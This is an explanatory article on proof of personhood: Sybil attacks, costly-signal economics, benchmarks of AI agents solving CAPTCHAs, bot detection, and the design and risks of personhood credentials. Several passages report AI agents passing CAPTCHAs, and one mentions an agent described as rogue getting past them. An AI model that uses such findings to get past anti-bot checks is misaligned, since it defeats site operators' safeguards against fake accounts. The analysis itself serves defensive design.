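# Proof of personhood: credible signals that an online user is human

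## What makes a signal of being human hard to fake?

Proof of personhood is any method by which an online user shows that they are human and, usually, that they hold no other account of the same kind. Website operators want such a method because accounts cost almost nothing to open, and someone with a few hundred of them can swing a poll, fill a forum with advertising or collect a sign-up bonus on each one. The most familiar defense is the CAPTCHA, an automated test meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Newer methods include the personhood credential, a digital credential that shows its holder is a real person without revealing anything else about them, and World ID, which enrolls people by scanning their irises. All of these methods need a signal that is easy for an ordinary person to give but expensive for someone running a thousand AI accounts.

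### Human, unique or named

A website might want to establish that a user is human, that they are only one user, or that they are a particular named person. Proving one of these does not always prove the others. Someone who solves ten CAPTCHAs to open ten accounts has shown, at best, that a human was present. A passport check can establish all three, but the website then learns a name it may not need. An online poll, for example, needs each voter to vote once, whoever they are. *Sybil Parties*, a 2006 paper by the computer scientist Bryan Ford, was early in distinguishing uniqueness from identity. It proposed a rule of one persona per person, which would let a site shut out an abuser without learning who the abuser was.

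*An Offline Foundation for Online Accountable Pseudonyms* (Ford and Strauss, 2008) compares online pseudonymity to a masked ball. The organizers can eject a guest who misbehaves without unmasking him, but this only keeps him out if they admit no latecomers. Otherwise he can change costume and come back in, as a banned user can on most websites by opening a new account.

### The Sybil attack

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many separate users. The name comes from a well-known case of multiple personality disorder, and *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) introduced it to computer security. The paper considers networks that store copies of a file on several strangers' computers so that no single failure destroys it. If those strangers are really one machine under several names, a single failure can destroy every copy.

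Douceur proved that the defenses are weak without a central authority to vouch for newcomers. Two newcomers can show that they are distinct only by doing something that one alone could not do, such as each solving a hard computational puzzle within a time limit. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can then pass as ρ participants. If the tests do not all happen at once, the attacker can solve the puzzles one after another and collect identities without limit.

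AI strengthens the attacker on both counts. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that online deception used to depend on human labor, which limited both its scale and its quality. The paper described two trends that remove those limits. AI-run accounts are getting harder to tell from people in their writing, their appearance on video and their behavior on websites. They are also getting cheaper, and anyone can download capable models and run them out of the developer's sight. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) adds that an operator can duplicate an AI agent's capabilities at close to zero marginal cost. If Douceur's ratio ρ is measured in plausible conversation instead of computing power, it was once roughly the number of people on the attacker's payroll and is now closer to the number of model copies the attacker can afford to run.

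### Costly signals

Economists and biologists worked out when a signal is credible long before people had to prove online that they were human. An employer cannot see in advance how productive an applicant will be, and every applicant has a reason to claim to be good. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) concluded that something an applicant chooses to acquire, such as an education, is evidence of productivity only if it is harder for less productive applicants to acquire, whether in money, time or psychological strain.

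His example has two kinds of worker, worth 1 and 2 to the employer. An amount *y* of education costs the weaker worker *y* and the stronger worker *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of education and 1 to everyone else. A weaker worker nets 1 without education and 2 − *y\** by qualifying for the higher wage, so they skip education if *y\** is above 1. A stronger worker nets 2 − *y\**/2 by qualifying, which is more than 1 as long as *y\** is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the two groups perfectly. Raising it from 1.1 to 1.9 costs the stronger workers more without sorting the groups any better.

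Suppose instead that education costs both groups *y*. The weaker workers skip it only if the threshold *y\** is above 1, and the stronger workers get it only if *y\** is below 1, so no threshold separates the two groups. A website has the same problem when software needs no more money or effort than people do to pass its test and gains as much from passing.

Biologists arrived at a similar idea when explaining the peacock's tail, which makes the bird conspicuous to predators and slows its escape. Zahavi (1975), in *Mate Selection*, suggested that peahens prefer long tails because of this danger, since a male who has survived with one has passed a test that a weaker male would fail and so cannot be bluffing. Grafen (1990), in *Biological Signals as Handicaps*, turned the argument into a mathematical model in which a male's fitness depends on how much he advertises, the quality females perceive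 in him and his true quality. Grafen proved that if such a signal is stable under evolution and better males advertise more, then the signal is honest and advertising in itself reduces a male's fitness. Under the same conditions, a little more advertising harms a worse male more, relative to what he gains by it, than it harms a better one.

*Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) showed that honest senders do not always have to waste something. Honesty depends on what a sender would lose by signaling falsely, and a true signal can take almost nothing to send. In the paper's simplest model, an animal loses nothing by signaling any quality up to its real one and dies if it signals more, so every animal signals truthfully and loses nothing. Sparrows come close to this. The black bib that marks a dominant male takes little to grow, but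 other sparrows attack a weak bird that wears a large one. They can check whether a bird is dominant by fighting it, whereas a peahen cannot check a male's genes before she mates.

For online accounts, this gives two requirements, which together make up the separating condition:

- the cost to a person is at most the benefit to that person;
- the cost to an impostor, per identity, is greater than the benefit to the impostor, per identity.

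A signal can take an honest user only two seconds, as long as faking it takes an impostor far more time, effort or money. This difference must hold for each identity because an impostor, unlike Spence's applicant, sends the signal repeatedly. A $10,000 tool that opens a million accounts adds only one cent to the cost of each.

A signal can also become easier to fake. Lachmann and colleagues warned that when a signal is hard to produce, natural selection favors senders who find easier ways to produce it, and the signal may eventually stop being reliable. This has already partly happened in one labor market. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the freelance-work site Freelancer.com after it gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. Workers with access sent letters that matched the job posts more closely, but the correlation between a well-matched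 letter and a callback immediately fell by 52%, and by more among experienced employers. Employers turned instead to applicants' work histories, which a writing tool does not supply.

### A worked example

Suppose an account on a website is worth $1 to a real user and 5 cents to a spammer. To sign up, they must solve a puzzle that takes 5 cents' worth of a person's time or 0.2 cents' worth of computing with an AI system. The real user solves it by hand and gains 95 cents. The spammer uses the AI system and gains 4.8 cents per account, so both sign up, and the spammer makes $48,000 from a million accounts.

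Making the puzzle harder does not help if both costs rise by the same factor. The site must make the puzzle more than 25 times as hard to push the spammer's cost above 5 cents, but the real user gives up at 20 times, when solving it costs the whole dollar.

Suppose the site replaces the puzzle with a reliable check that limits each person to one account. A real user has to enroll only once and will accept any check that costs less than $1. The spammer can get one account on the same terms, but for each further account must pay $20 to recruit another person, and would gain only 5 cents from it.

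That wide margin assumes that the $20 buys a single account worth 5 cents. If the recruit's enrollment instead opens an account at every participating website, a spammer who can use more than 400 of those accounts comes out ahead. Recruitment is also profitable if a single account brings in $30, for instance through a cash grant to each new member, so whether the separating condition holds always depends on how much a faker can gain.

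### Where the difficulty comes from

A signal of personhood can be hard to fake because it requires an ability that machines lack, a payment, a body or document that exists offline, or other people to vouch for the user. CAPTCHAs rely on ability, as do filters that look for nonhuman patterns in how a visitor uses a page. Both work only as long as machines lack the ability being tested, and Adler and colleagues judged in 2024 that they would not withstand highly capable AI.

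Even a fee that is the same for everyone can work if honest users value an account more than impostors do. In the example above, a ten-cent fee would keep out the spammer but not a fraudster who expects to make $3 from each account. A fee above $3 would also drive away the user who values the account at $1. Adler and colleagues object that paid subscriptions burden people with low incomes most and fail to stop the most profitable abuse. Some sites require a valid credit card without charging it, but users can get around this with virtual cards.

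In practice, requiring a phone number makes an account more expensive but doesn't tie it to a physical phone, because services sell virtual numbers in bulk. Adler and colleagues conclude that phone numbers, email addresses and even hardware security keys are not scarce enough to show that one user is distinct from another. The requirement also shuts out people without a phone. Ford and Strauss recount an older case that shows how unevenly such identifiers can be distributed. Many sites once counted each internet address as one voter. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology had inherited a block of 2²⁴ addresses, nearly 17 million, from the internet's early days, and in 1999 its students stuffed the ballot in a poll on the news site Slashdot.

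Selfie checks, in which a user sends a photograph of themselves holding a matching driver's license, are meant to verify both the person and the document. But the website receives only a picture, which AI tools can generate. Fraudsters can also buy photographs of real people holding their passports. Adler and colleagues also criticize these checks on privacy grounds, because they collect a name, a face and an ID number just to establish that a user is a person. Live video calls have the same weaknesses, and by 2024 impostors had used convincing fake video of company executives. An in-person appointment or an iris scanner examines the body itself, which avoids the problem of forged pictures but not all other problems.

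Software that detects AI-generated text and images appears on the same list of existing defenses, but it checks how content was made, not whether a real person is behind the account. It would miss a thousand fake accounts that only repost what real people wrote.

Vouching needs no equipment, since people recognize their friends. It can extend a check made by other means but is a poor substitute for one. Douceur showed that if a newcomer needs *q* vouchers, an attacker who gets *q* identities accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (Ford, 2020) describes a slower attack, in which one person meets separate circles of real people under separate names and collects honest vouchers from each. A network strict enough to prevent this would have to intrude on its members' private lives and would exclude people with few connections.

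### Pseudonym parties

Ford's own proposal relies on physical presence, without biometrics or names. In the version by Ford and Strauss, people gather at local parties held everywhere on the same day each year. Each attendee gets a certificate, without showing identification, and a hand stamp that takes a few days to wear off, so nobody can collect a second certificate at another party. The certificate lets its holder open one account at each participating website for a year. Ford and Strauss thought the costs might resemble those of elections, typically $1 to $3 per voter in developed countries. That would be too much to pay for one account in the example above, but it is little for a year's use of many accounts.

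Borge, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues (2017) coined the term "proof of personhood" for a later version of this scheme, in *Proof-of-Personhood*. They modelled the term on "proof of work" and "proof of stake", which give influence over a cryptocurrency to whoever uses the most computing power or holds the most coins. They wanted a currency in which each person had an equal chance to create new money. At their parties, the doors close at a fixed time, observers film the event, and guests may cover their faces.

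Pseudonym parties shift the risk of cheating from the guests to the hosts, who could issue more tokens than there were people in the room. In 2020, Ford proposed publishing the list of anonymous tokens so that anyone who attended can compare its length with the crowd they saw. Two problems remain. Some people cannot come on the day, and spammers can buy guests' tokens, although they must pay for each one. Ford, who invented the parties, nonetheless concluded from what he called an informal analysis that linked pseudonym parties were the only plausible way to be inclusive, equal, secure and private all at once.

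Another problem is how to use a token without leaving a trail. In the 2008 design, a server matched each certificate to its accounts, and users had to trust whoever ran it to keep those connections secret. Cryptography can remove the need for that trust with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a standard illustration, you have a red ball and a green ball, and a color-blind friend doubts that they differ. The friend hides the balls, swaps them or not, and shows them again, and you say whether they were swapped. Someone who was bluffing would guess right half the time, so their chance of giving twenty correct answers in a row would be about one in a million. Your answers can therefore convince the friend that the balls differ without revealing which one is red.

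A user can prove that they hold a valid token without showing which one. Borge and colleagues used a related tool, a signature that shows only that one of the guests on a party's published list of keys made it. A guest's signatures always produce the same tag at any one website, so the site can refuse a second account without learning which guest it refused. The signature doesn't show that the list itself is honest, so if the hosts added fifty extra keys, the site would accept all fifty.

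## Do CAPTCHAs still tell people from AI?

A CAPTCHA is much easier to set up than a pseudonym party, because the visitor only has to do something that software cannot. Luis von Ahn and colleagues set out the theory in *CAPTCHA* (2003). In their scheme, a program generates and grades tests without needing to be able to pass them. For example, it can pick a random word, warp the letters into a hard-to-read picture, and compare the visitor's answer with the original word.

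Von Ahn and colleagues modelled CAPTCHAs on cryptography, where a code is secure as long as nobody can solve the mathematical problem behind it. A CAPTCHA relies instead on an open problem in AI, which they counted as hard if no existing program could solve it and AI researchers agreed that such a program would be difficult to write. They thought the test would be useful whether it kept bots out or was broken, because breaking it would mean solving an open problem in AI. That would help AI research but leave the website without a test.

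Cryptographers can respond to faster computers by choosing a longer key, which adds far more work for an attacker than for a user. CAPTCHAs have no equivalent, because warping the letters further makes them harder for people to read too, and only software gets better at reading them each year.

Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik published an attack on one distorted-text CAPTCHA in 2003, the same year as the founding paper, and neural networks later learned to read such text better than people. Websites switched to photo grids, where a visitor might have to click every traffic light, but eventually image-recognition software could solve those too. Some sites then adopted small logic puzzles, and others adopted background scoring, which rates a visitor's device and behavior and may not show a puzzle.

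By 2023, bots were better than people at solving older CAPTCHAs. In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023), Searles and colleagues compared people's measured performance with published results for bots. Across several common types, including distorted text, people answered correctly 50–85% of the time and bots 85–100%. A site that blocked everyone who failed would therefore have blocked a larger share of people than of bots.

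### Puzzles against AI agents

The bots in those comparisons were mostly programs written for one kind of puzzle. An attacker can now use a general-purpose AI model instead. *COGNITION* (2025) tested seven such models on 18 types of CAPTCHA in real use and found that they easily passed most recognition-based types, although a few types remained difficult. *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs*, by Roundtable, a company that sells bot detection, tested three models on Google's reCAPTCHA v2, the familiar photo grid. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 60% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%. GPT-5 did much worse, largely because it reasoned for so long that the puzzles timed out. At a 60% pass rate, an attacker who can retry needs fewer than two attempts per pass on average.

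Two 2026 benchmarks tested AI agents, meaning models that operate a web browser by looking at the page, clicking and dragging. In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) first ran agents on existing logic puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 had a 100% success rate on a puzzle that involves picking out an animal, and models solved a harder bingo-based puzzle 80–90% of the time.

The researchers then designed 27 new types of puzzle based on tasks that people do easily and agents do badly, such as recognizing a shape that is visible only while it moves, or keeping track of a hidden object. People solved 98.8% of these, in 31 seconds on average. The best agent, which ran on GPT-5.2, solved 5.9%, and the other five models solved between 0.9% and 3.2%. More reasoning hardly helped. Gemini 3 Flash solved 0.6% at its lowest reasoning setting and 3.2% at its highest.

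This gap is partly a result of how the researchers chose the puzzles. Before the main test, they tried each candidate type on Gemini 3 Flash and on people, and kept it only if the model solved fewer than 30% of the samples and people solved more than 90%.

Selection does not explain the whole result, because most scores were far below 30% and the five models not used in the filtering also did badly. But models of the same generation tend to have similar weaknesses. The benchmark is good evidence that people could still invent puzzles that the models of early 2026 failed, but we can infer little from it about how those models would do on puzzles that weren't screened against them.

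Screening puzzles against one model also gives uneven protection against others. Gemini 3 Flash and four other models solved none of the puzzles of one jigsaw type, but Claude Opus 4.5 solved 60%. On a smaller set of puzzles, Claude Opus 4.5 scored from 0% to 4.4% depending on the agent software that connected it to the browser. These scores are all low, but they suggest that better software could improve agents somewhat even without a better model.

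The second benchmark used more familiar puzzles. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on ten types, including typing out distorted text, sliding a piece into place and clicking icons in a given order. It also tested them on three variations. The first surrounded the puzzle with irrelevant or misleading content. The second made five of the types harder, for instance by requiring a piece to fit more exactly. The third covered eight types and accepted a correct answer only if the agent's recorded clicks and drags were consistent with actually solving the puzzle. The three strongest agents scored as follows.

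| Agent | Ten types, clean page | Ten types, cluttered page | Five types, harder variants | Eight types, solving process checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 79% | 62% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 66% | 24% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 70% | 37% | 26% |

The drop from 90% to 62% understates the effect of the harder variants on Claude, because the columns cover different sets of puzzles. Claude averaged about 98% on the ordinary versions of the same five types. Its score fell even more on the process check, from 88% to 24% on the same eight types, and Gemini scored highest on that check, at 45%.

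Checking how a user solves the puzzle therefore looks more promising than making the puzzle harder. But an agent that passes 45% of the time needs only two or three attempts per pass. A site would also need to know how many people the check rejects, since someone with a trackpad or a tremor may not drag a puzzle piece in the expected way. The agents also weren't trying to satisfy this check, whereas an attacker would be.

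Developers have since released stronger models than those tested in these two benchmarks, but the evidence on them is anecdotal. Anthropic's Mythos 5 got past CAPTCHAs only after well over a hundred pages of transcript, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reveals Rogue AI Agents Hate CAPTCHAs* (2026). In *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, security expert Schneier (2026) compared this with unofficial reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot", a browser game made of CAPTCHA-like challenges. He wrote that it was hard to know what to believe.

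### Detection in the background

Many sites now try to detect bots without using puzzles. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* (undated) tested five such systems, including the company's own product, Proof of Human, against 150 bot sessions each. A third of the sessions used simple scripts, a third used browser automation tools and a third used AI agents. The systems caught between 33% and 87% of the bots.

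In Roundtable's own comparison with its rivals, its product caught AI agents most often. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 and hCaptcha came next, although reCAPTCHA v3 missed OpenAI's ChatGPT agent on a sign-up form. Roundtable chose the tasks, agents and settings, so the results need outside confirmation.

The two weakest systems, Cloudflare Turnstile and FingerprintJS Pro, mainly checked the visitor's device and network. This detects a script with a fake browser but not an agent that runs in a real one. The three better systems also checked behavior, such as how the visitor typed.

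Roundtable did not test how often each system mistook a person for a bot. This is a serious gap, because a system that flagged every visitor would catch 100% of bots. For hCaptcha, Roundtable counted a bot as caught whenever it received a puzzle and did not solve it. Many agents declined to try, and most of those that did try solved the puzzle easily, so hCaptcha's score depended partly on how many agents attempted it.

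hCaptcha gives a very different account of its puzzles. In a post from February 2026, hCaptcha (2026) accepted that AI models had become better at solving puzzles but argued that its puzzles had kept pace. The company runs many kinds at once and withdraws or changes any kind that bots start to solve. It expects differences between human and machine perception to remain useful for years. As evidence, it reported that total attack volume regularly falls by 70–90% on sites that install its paid service, even where they already had other defenses.

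Both companies could be right, because they measured different things. Roundtable measured the share of bots that a system recognized. hCaptcha measured all hostile traffic to a site before and after the site installed its service. Most of that traffic may come from simple scripts or from attackers who leave for an easier target. A large fall in attacks is worth paying for, but it is not evidence that the users who get through are human. hCaptcha also produced its figures itself, using data from customers who had chosen to buy the service.

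### What it costs to pass

hCaptcha's post says that raising the attacker's costs is one of the purposes of a CAPTCHA, and by that standard a test can be useful without being unbeatable. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining CAPTCHA*, likewise calls the premise of the CAPTCHA economic: the task should be cheap for a person and expensive for software. This is the separating condition again, and it makes the price of a pass more important than the success rate.

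Liu and colleagues argue that their puzzles would ruin an attacker financially. GPT-5.2 solved 5.9% of the puzzles at a cost of $3,122. But Gemini 3 Flash solved 3.2% for only $6.50. The benchmark has a full set of 519 puzzles and a subset of 135. Whichever set each cost covers, GPT-5.2 cost more than $100 per solved puzzle, and Gemini 3 Flash at most about $1.50. Even Gemini 3 Flash would cost too much for a spammer who gains 5 cents from each account. A fraudster who gains $3 could afford it, if the site allowed the 30 or so attempts needed for each success. Liu and colleagues point out that a site can limit attempts, which would help considerably.

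Attackers can also pay people to solve CAPTCHAs instead of using AI. According to an annual study of bots quoted on the web page *Problems*, which names no author, many CAPTCHA-solving services now combine AI with paid human solvers. No matter how badly software does on a puzzle, an attacker need not pay much more than it costs to have a person solve it.

Suppose an attacker pays a solver $2 an hour. The 31 seconds that people took on the new puzzles then cost the attacker about 1.7 cents, so the spammer who gains 5 cents per account still profits. Making the puzzle three times as long would raise the cost to just over 5 cents and drive the spammer away. Deterring the fraudster who gains $3 would require a puzzle that takes more than an hour and a half.

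No ordinary user would sit through that. Each extra minute also tends to cost users more than attackers, because attackers can hire wherever wages are lowest. For someone who values their time at $20 an hour, the 31-second puzzle costs 17 cents, ten times what the attacker pays. The condition can still hold where an account is worth a lot to its owner and almost nothing to a spammer, which fits hCaptcha's report of large but incomplete reductions in attacks. It fails for the most profitable kinds of abuse, and better puzzles cannot change that as long as attackers can pay people to solve them.

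Passing a CAPTCHA does not show that the account's owner solved it, since a paid worker may solve hundreds in a day for someone else.

### Disabled users and tracking

Some people cannot pass CAPTCHAs at all. Live Science's *Are CAPTCHAs obsolete in the age of AI?* notes that the tests can amount to discrimination against disabled people, especially those with visual disabilities. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the burden may fall more heavily on disabled users and suggest adjustable difficulty and alternatives to visual puzzles. But the problem is hard to fix in their own 27 puzzle types, which work because they require users to perceive shadows, depth and motion well and control a pointer accurately. The features that stop an agent would also stop many blind people and some people with limited use of their hands. The 98.8% average comes from people who can see the screen, so it doesn't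 measure how these users would do.

A site can offer a spoken alternative, but an attacker may then choose whichever version is easier for software. A blind person might also want an AI agent to fill in the form, which the CAPTCHA is meant to prevent. hCaptcha expects more people to use such agents and lets its customers decide whether to block them, challenge them or restrict them to parts of a site. It wants legitimate agents to identify themselves. That would help a site recognize them, but the site still wouldn't know whether a hundred agents were working for a hundred people or for one.

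Background scoring lets most visitors skip the puzzle but requires information about them. According to Live Science, these systems may check whether a request comes from a genuine device, how many automated requests its internet address has sent, how the visitor moves around the page and what cookies remain from earlier browsing. Roundtable, a competitor, reports in *Proof of Human. Creating the Invisible Turing Test for the Internet* that Google says reCAPTCHA v3 analyzes behavior across the web, including mouse movements, typing patterns and browsing history.

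hCaptcha replies that its service can work without personally identifying information. Even so, a system that judges people by their past behavior has less to go on when they clear their cookies or share an internet address with many strangers, and it may treat them as suspicious for that reason. Visitors who protect their privacy are then more likely to face the puzzle. A personhood credential would avoid both the puzzle and the tracking by having an outside body check the person once.

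## How would personhood credentials work, and what could go wrong?

An issuer checks that someone is a person and gives them a personhood credential, which they can show to any website or app that asks. Adler and 31 colleagues from technology companies, universities and nonprofits set out the idea in August 2024. They believed that AI systems could not pass as a person offline or break strong cryptography, so an offline check would stop an AI system from obtaining a credential and cryptography would stop it from forging one.

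The proposal sets two requirements for personhood credentials. Under the credential limit, an issuer gives each person at most one credential and takes steps, such as setting expiry dates, to limit the damage when someone else obtains it. Under unlinkable pseudonymity, a holder has a different pseudonym at each service, and nobody can use the credential to match these pseudonyms to each other or to the holder, even if the issuer and the services pool their records.

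Many designs could meet both requirements. A government could, for example, offer a credential to everyone with a tax number, without using biometrics. Adler and colleagues did not endorse one design, and they disagreed among themselves about whether to start from ID documents, biometrics or social connections. Two of the three corresponding authors worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, also co-founded the company behind World ID, but they wrote that they were not endorsing that system.

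### From enrollment to sign-up

In *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, described a simple version of the mechanism. With an issuer added, it works like this:

1. The user's phone generates a long random secret, *s*, and keeps it.
2. The phone puts *s* through a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do but infeasible to reverse, and sends the result, H(*s*), to the issuer.
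3. The issuer checks that the applicant is a person who has not enrolled before, then adds H(*s*) to a public list.
4. When the user signs up for a service, the phone computes H(*s*, service name). This code is the user's service-specific pseudonym.
5. The phone sends the pseudonym with a zero-knowledge proof that it comes from the same secret as one of the entries on the list. The proof does not reveal which entry.

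If the user tries to open a second account at the same service, even with a new email address or browser, the phone produces the same pseudonym because the secret and the service name are the same. The service finds that pseudonym in its records and refuses. Another service has a different name, so the phone produces a different pseudonym there, and the two services cannot use the pseudonyms to match their records. The issuer may know whose entry H(*s*) is, but it cannot compute that person's pseudonyms without *s*.

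A service that wants to allow three accounts per person can have the phone include a number from 1 to 3 in the calculation. This limits each user to three unrelated pseudonyms. Designers of digital cash used similar codes to stop people from spending the same coin twice.

The protection covers only the credential, so two services can still match a user who gives both the same email address or whose browser has an unusual combination of settings.

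The issuer does not have to meet the applicant if it can rely on someone else's earlier check. Getting a passport usually involves an in-person step, and the chip in a modern passport holds data that the government has digitally signed, which is much harder to fake than a photograph of the document. The issuer can record that a passport number has been used without recording which entry on the list it led to.

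The issuer cannot tell which entry belongs to whom, which protects privacy but means it cannot cancel the right entry when someone loses their phone. If it issues a replacement anyway, anyone who pretends to have lost a phone gets two credentials. Adler and colleagues suggest backup codes, or credentials that expire so soon that the user can wait for the next one.

### The case for several issuers

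Adler and colleagues favor having several issuers, each of which gives a person only one credential. With a single issuer, anyone who objected to its methods would have to accept them or go without a credential. The limit is needed because services could not use credentials to limit anyone if people could get as many as they wanted.

If a site accepts three issuers and allows one account per credential, each person can open up to three accounts. An attacker who wants 10,000 fake accounts then needs the credentials of at least 3,334 people. With one issuer the attacker would need 10,000 people, and with ten issuers only 1,000. If $20 buys all three of a recruit's credentials, the 3,334 recruits cost $66,680, or about $6.67 per account. A spammer who gains 5 cents from each account would lose money at that price, but a fraudster who gains $30 would still profit.

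A site can make this harder by choosing issuers that enroll different people, such as two states that each accept only their own residents. Issuers that rely on the same ID card could also check with each other whether someone has already enrolled with it, although some users may have chosen one issuer to avoid dealing with another.

### Lending and selling credentials

Enrollment shows that a real person was present at the time. The holder can later lend or sell the credential, or someone can force them to hand it over.

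A credential bought from its holder is less useful to an attacker if each service limits it to one account. A paid CAPTCHA solver can sell hundreds of passes a day for the same site, but a credential holder can sell only one account there. Adler and colleagues expect that without such limits, "authentication farms" would appear, where people verify account after account and pass them to AI systems. They also propose expiry dates and repeated checks, so that a buyer has to keep going back to the original holder.

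Idena, a blockchain network that paid rewards to verified people, tried an unusually strict version of repeated checks. Every one to three weeks, all members had to log in at the same moment and solve six picture puzzles within two minutes, which hardly anyone could do for more than one account. In *Compressed to 0*, Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024) studied the network from its launch in August 2019 to May 2022 and found that bots had not managed to create fake accounts.

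Idena also discouraged members from selling accounts. A fifth of all rewards stayed locked in the account. A seller who kept a copy of the secret key could withdraw that money after the sale, and doing so cancelled the account. But operators could control accounts without buying them. They got real people to keep solving the puzzles, sometimes for a share of the rewards, and used those people's keys.

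By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least 40% of the accounts and about 48% of the rewards, and just three controlled about 19% of the accounts. Ohlhaver and colleagues found that some groups were cooperative but "puppeteers" ran most. A member could earn only $2 to $14 for about half an hour's work in each round.

Nikulin founded Idena, and both he and Berman held its tokens, but the findings are unflattering to the network. They may not apply fully to a credential that pays its holders nothing, since Idena's rewards gave operators a reason to collect accounts. Still, they expose a weakness in repeated checks, which confirm that the original person is willing to take part but not that this person controls the account. Operators could keep passing the checks as long as their members cooperated.

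### AI users, impostors and agents

Even an honest credential holder can let an AI system write every post. A romance scammer can do the same with a dating profile, but would have one or a few profiles instead of hundreds.

A holder can also pose as a celebrity, because the credential contains no name for the site to check. If the site discovers the deception, it can ban the pseudonym, which stops the impostor from returning with the same credential. But if the site accepts credentials from three issuers, the impostor may be able to return twice more, using credentials from the other two.

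Credentials could also help with AI agents that identify themselves openly. If each agent presents a pseudonym from its user's credential, a site can count the people behind the agents, which self-identification alone does not allow. A buyer at an online auction could no longer send ten agents with low offers to convince the seller that an item was worth little. The site could also suspend a user whose agent misbehaved.

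Adler and colleagues think verifying AI agents with personhood credentials could work even if it were voluntary. People with well-behaved agents would have a reason to verify them, so other users would become suspicious of agents without a credential. But someone harmed by an agent may want to sue the person behind it, which requires that person's name. Someone could also use other people's credentials to verify their own agents.

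### Can AI break the cryptography?

In 2024, Adler and colleagues noted that neither people nor AI systems had an efficient way to solve certain mathematical problems on which cryptography relies. That assumption is now less certain. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms and said there was no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards published by the US standards agency NIST, which use different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers.

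*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a more specific warning from Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing. He advised people to assume the problem affects anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves, two widely used kinds of public-key cryptography.

Many credential designs use elliptic curves. An attacker who could forge an issuer's signature or a zero-knowledge proof would not need to recruit anyone, and each extra fake account would cost almost nothing. Privacy could also fail in designs where the issuer's list contains elliptic-curve public keys, because anyone who could work out the secret behind a key could compute that person's pseudonyms at every service, including those from years ago. The hashed list described above would not expose its secrets in this way, but an attacker might still be able to forge the proof that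 goes with it.

Moving to newer mathematics should help but does not guarantee security. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that researchers using an AI model had significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme also meant to withstand quantum computers, although the attack did not affect any system in use. According to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, readiness now depends more on agility than on faith in any single algorithm. For an issuer, agility means being able to replace its cryptography for every holder. Short expiry dates would make this easier, since holders would already be renewing their credentials regularly.

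### Exclusion and control

Around 850 million people have no official identity document, according to a 2023 World Bank figure that Adler and colleagues cite. A site that accepted only credentials based on government ID would exclude them. Biometrics could reach many of them, but some people have injuries that prevent a scan, and accuracy can differ between demographic groups. Adler and colleagues recommend offering several kinds of credential and requiring one only for extra features, so that everyone can still use the basic service. Both measures weaken the protection, because each additional issuer may let an attacker get another account through each person they recruit, and bots can still use the basic service.

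Issuers would also gain power. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents or, as Buterin warns, create millions of fake identities to sway online votes. The cryptography does not stop an issuer from cheating, just as it does not stop the hosts of a pseudonym party. Adler and colleagues suggest independent audits, open-source software and oversight by a body like ICANN, through which governments, companies and others coordinate internet domain names. An audit might catch fake identities, but a dissident whom the government refuses to enroll would still need another issuer and sites that accept its credentials.

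Services would gain power too. A ban that keeps out a spammer for good also keeps out someone whom the site banned by mistake.

Sites may also start asking for credentials they do not need. Asking for a passport scan drives visitors away and leaves the site with sensitive data to protect. Credentials reduce both problems, so even a recipe site might ask for one. If people refused, other users could assume their posts came from bots.

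Adler and colleagues want credentials to replace ID checks on sites that do not need a user's name, which would improve privacy. They leave open whether laws that stop services from demanding government ID should also cover credentials based on that ID. India's Supreme Court, for example, has ruled that banks cannot require details of Aadhaar, the national biometric ID, to open an account. Without such rules, credential checks could spread, because nothing in the technology prevents it.

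### Does one identity per person endanger pseudonymity?

Buterin welcomes zero-knowledge proofs but objects to limiting each person to one identity. An ordinary person can open about five Google accounts today, and might use one under their own name and another to discuss their health. If a social media site allows only one account per person, they have to choose between these uses, and may have less pseudonymity than before even if the cryptography works perfectly.

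The limit also makes coercion easier. Anyone who obtains *s* can compute the holder's pseudonym at every service, so a government or an employer could demand *s* and see everything the person has done under those pseudonyms. At present, someone pressured to disclose their accounts can leave out one that nobody knows about. A system could require the service's help to compute each pseudonym, so that holders could not reveal them on their own. Buterin thinks this would make coercion harder but not impossible.

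Even a publicly known limit of five identities would be risky, because an official could demand all five. The objection also applies to a system with three issuers if most people enroll with all of them. Buterin prefers "pluralistic identity", in which people prove themselves in many ways and no single issuer comes close to serving everyone. Human Passport, formerly Gitcoin Passport, does something similar by combining several weak signals into a score, according to IPTF, a privacy project on Ethereum's website.

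Buterin thinks *N* identities should ideally cost *N*². If one cost $1, ten would cost $100 and a thousand would cost $1 million, so a second or third identity would be affordable but a large collection would not. He reasons that someone with ten times the resources has ten times the votes and also gains ten times as much from each vote, for a hundred times the total benefit.

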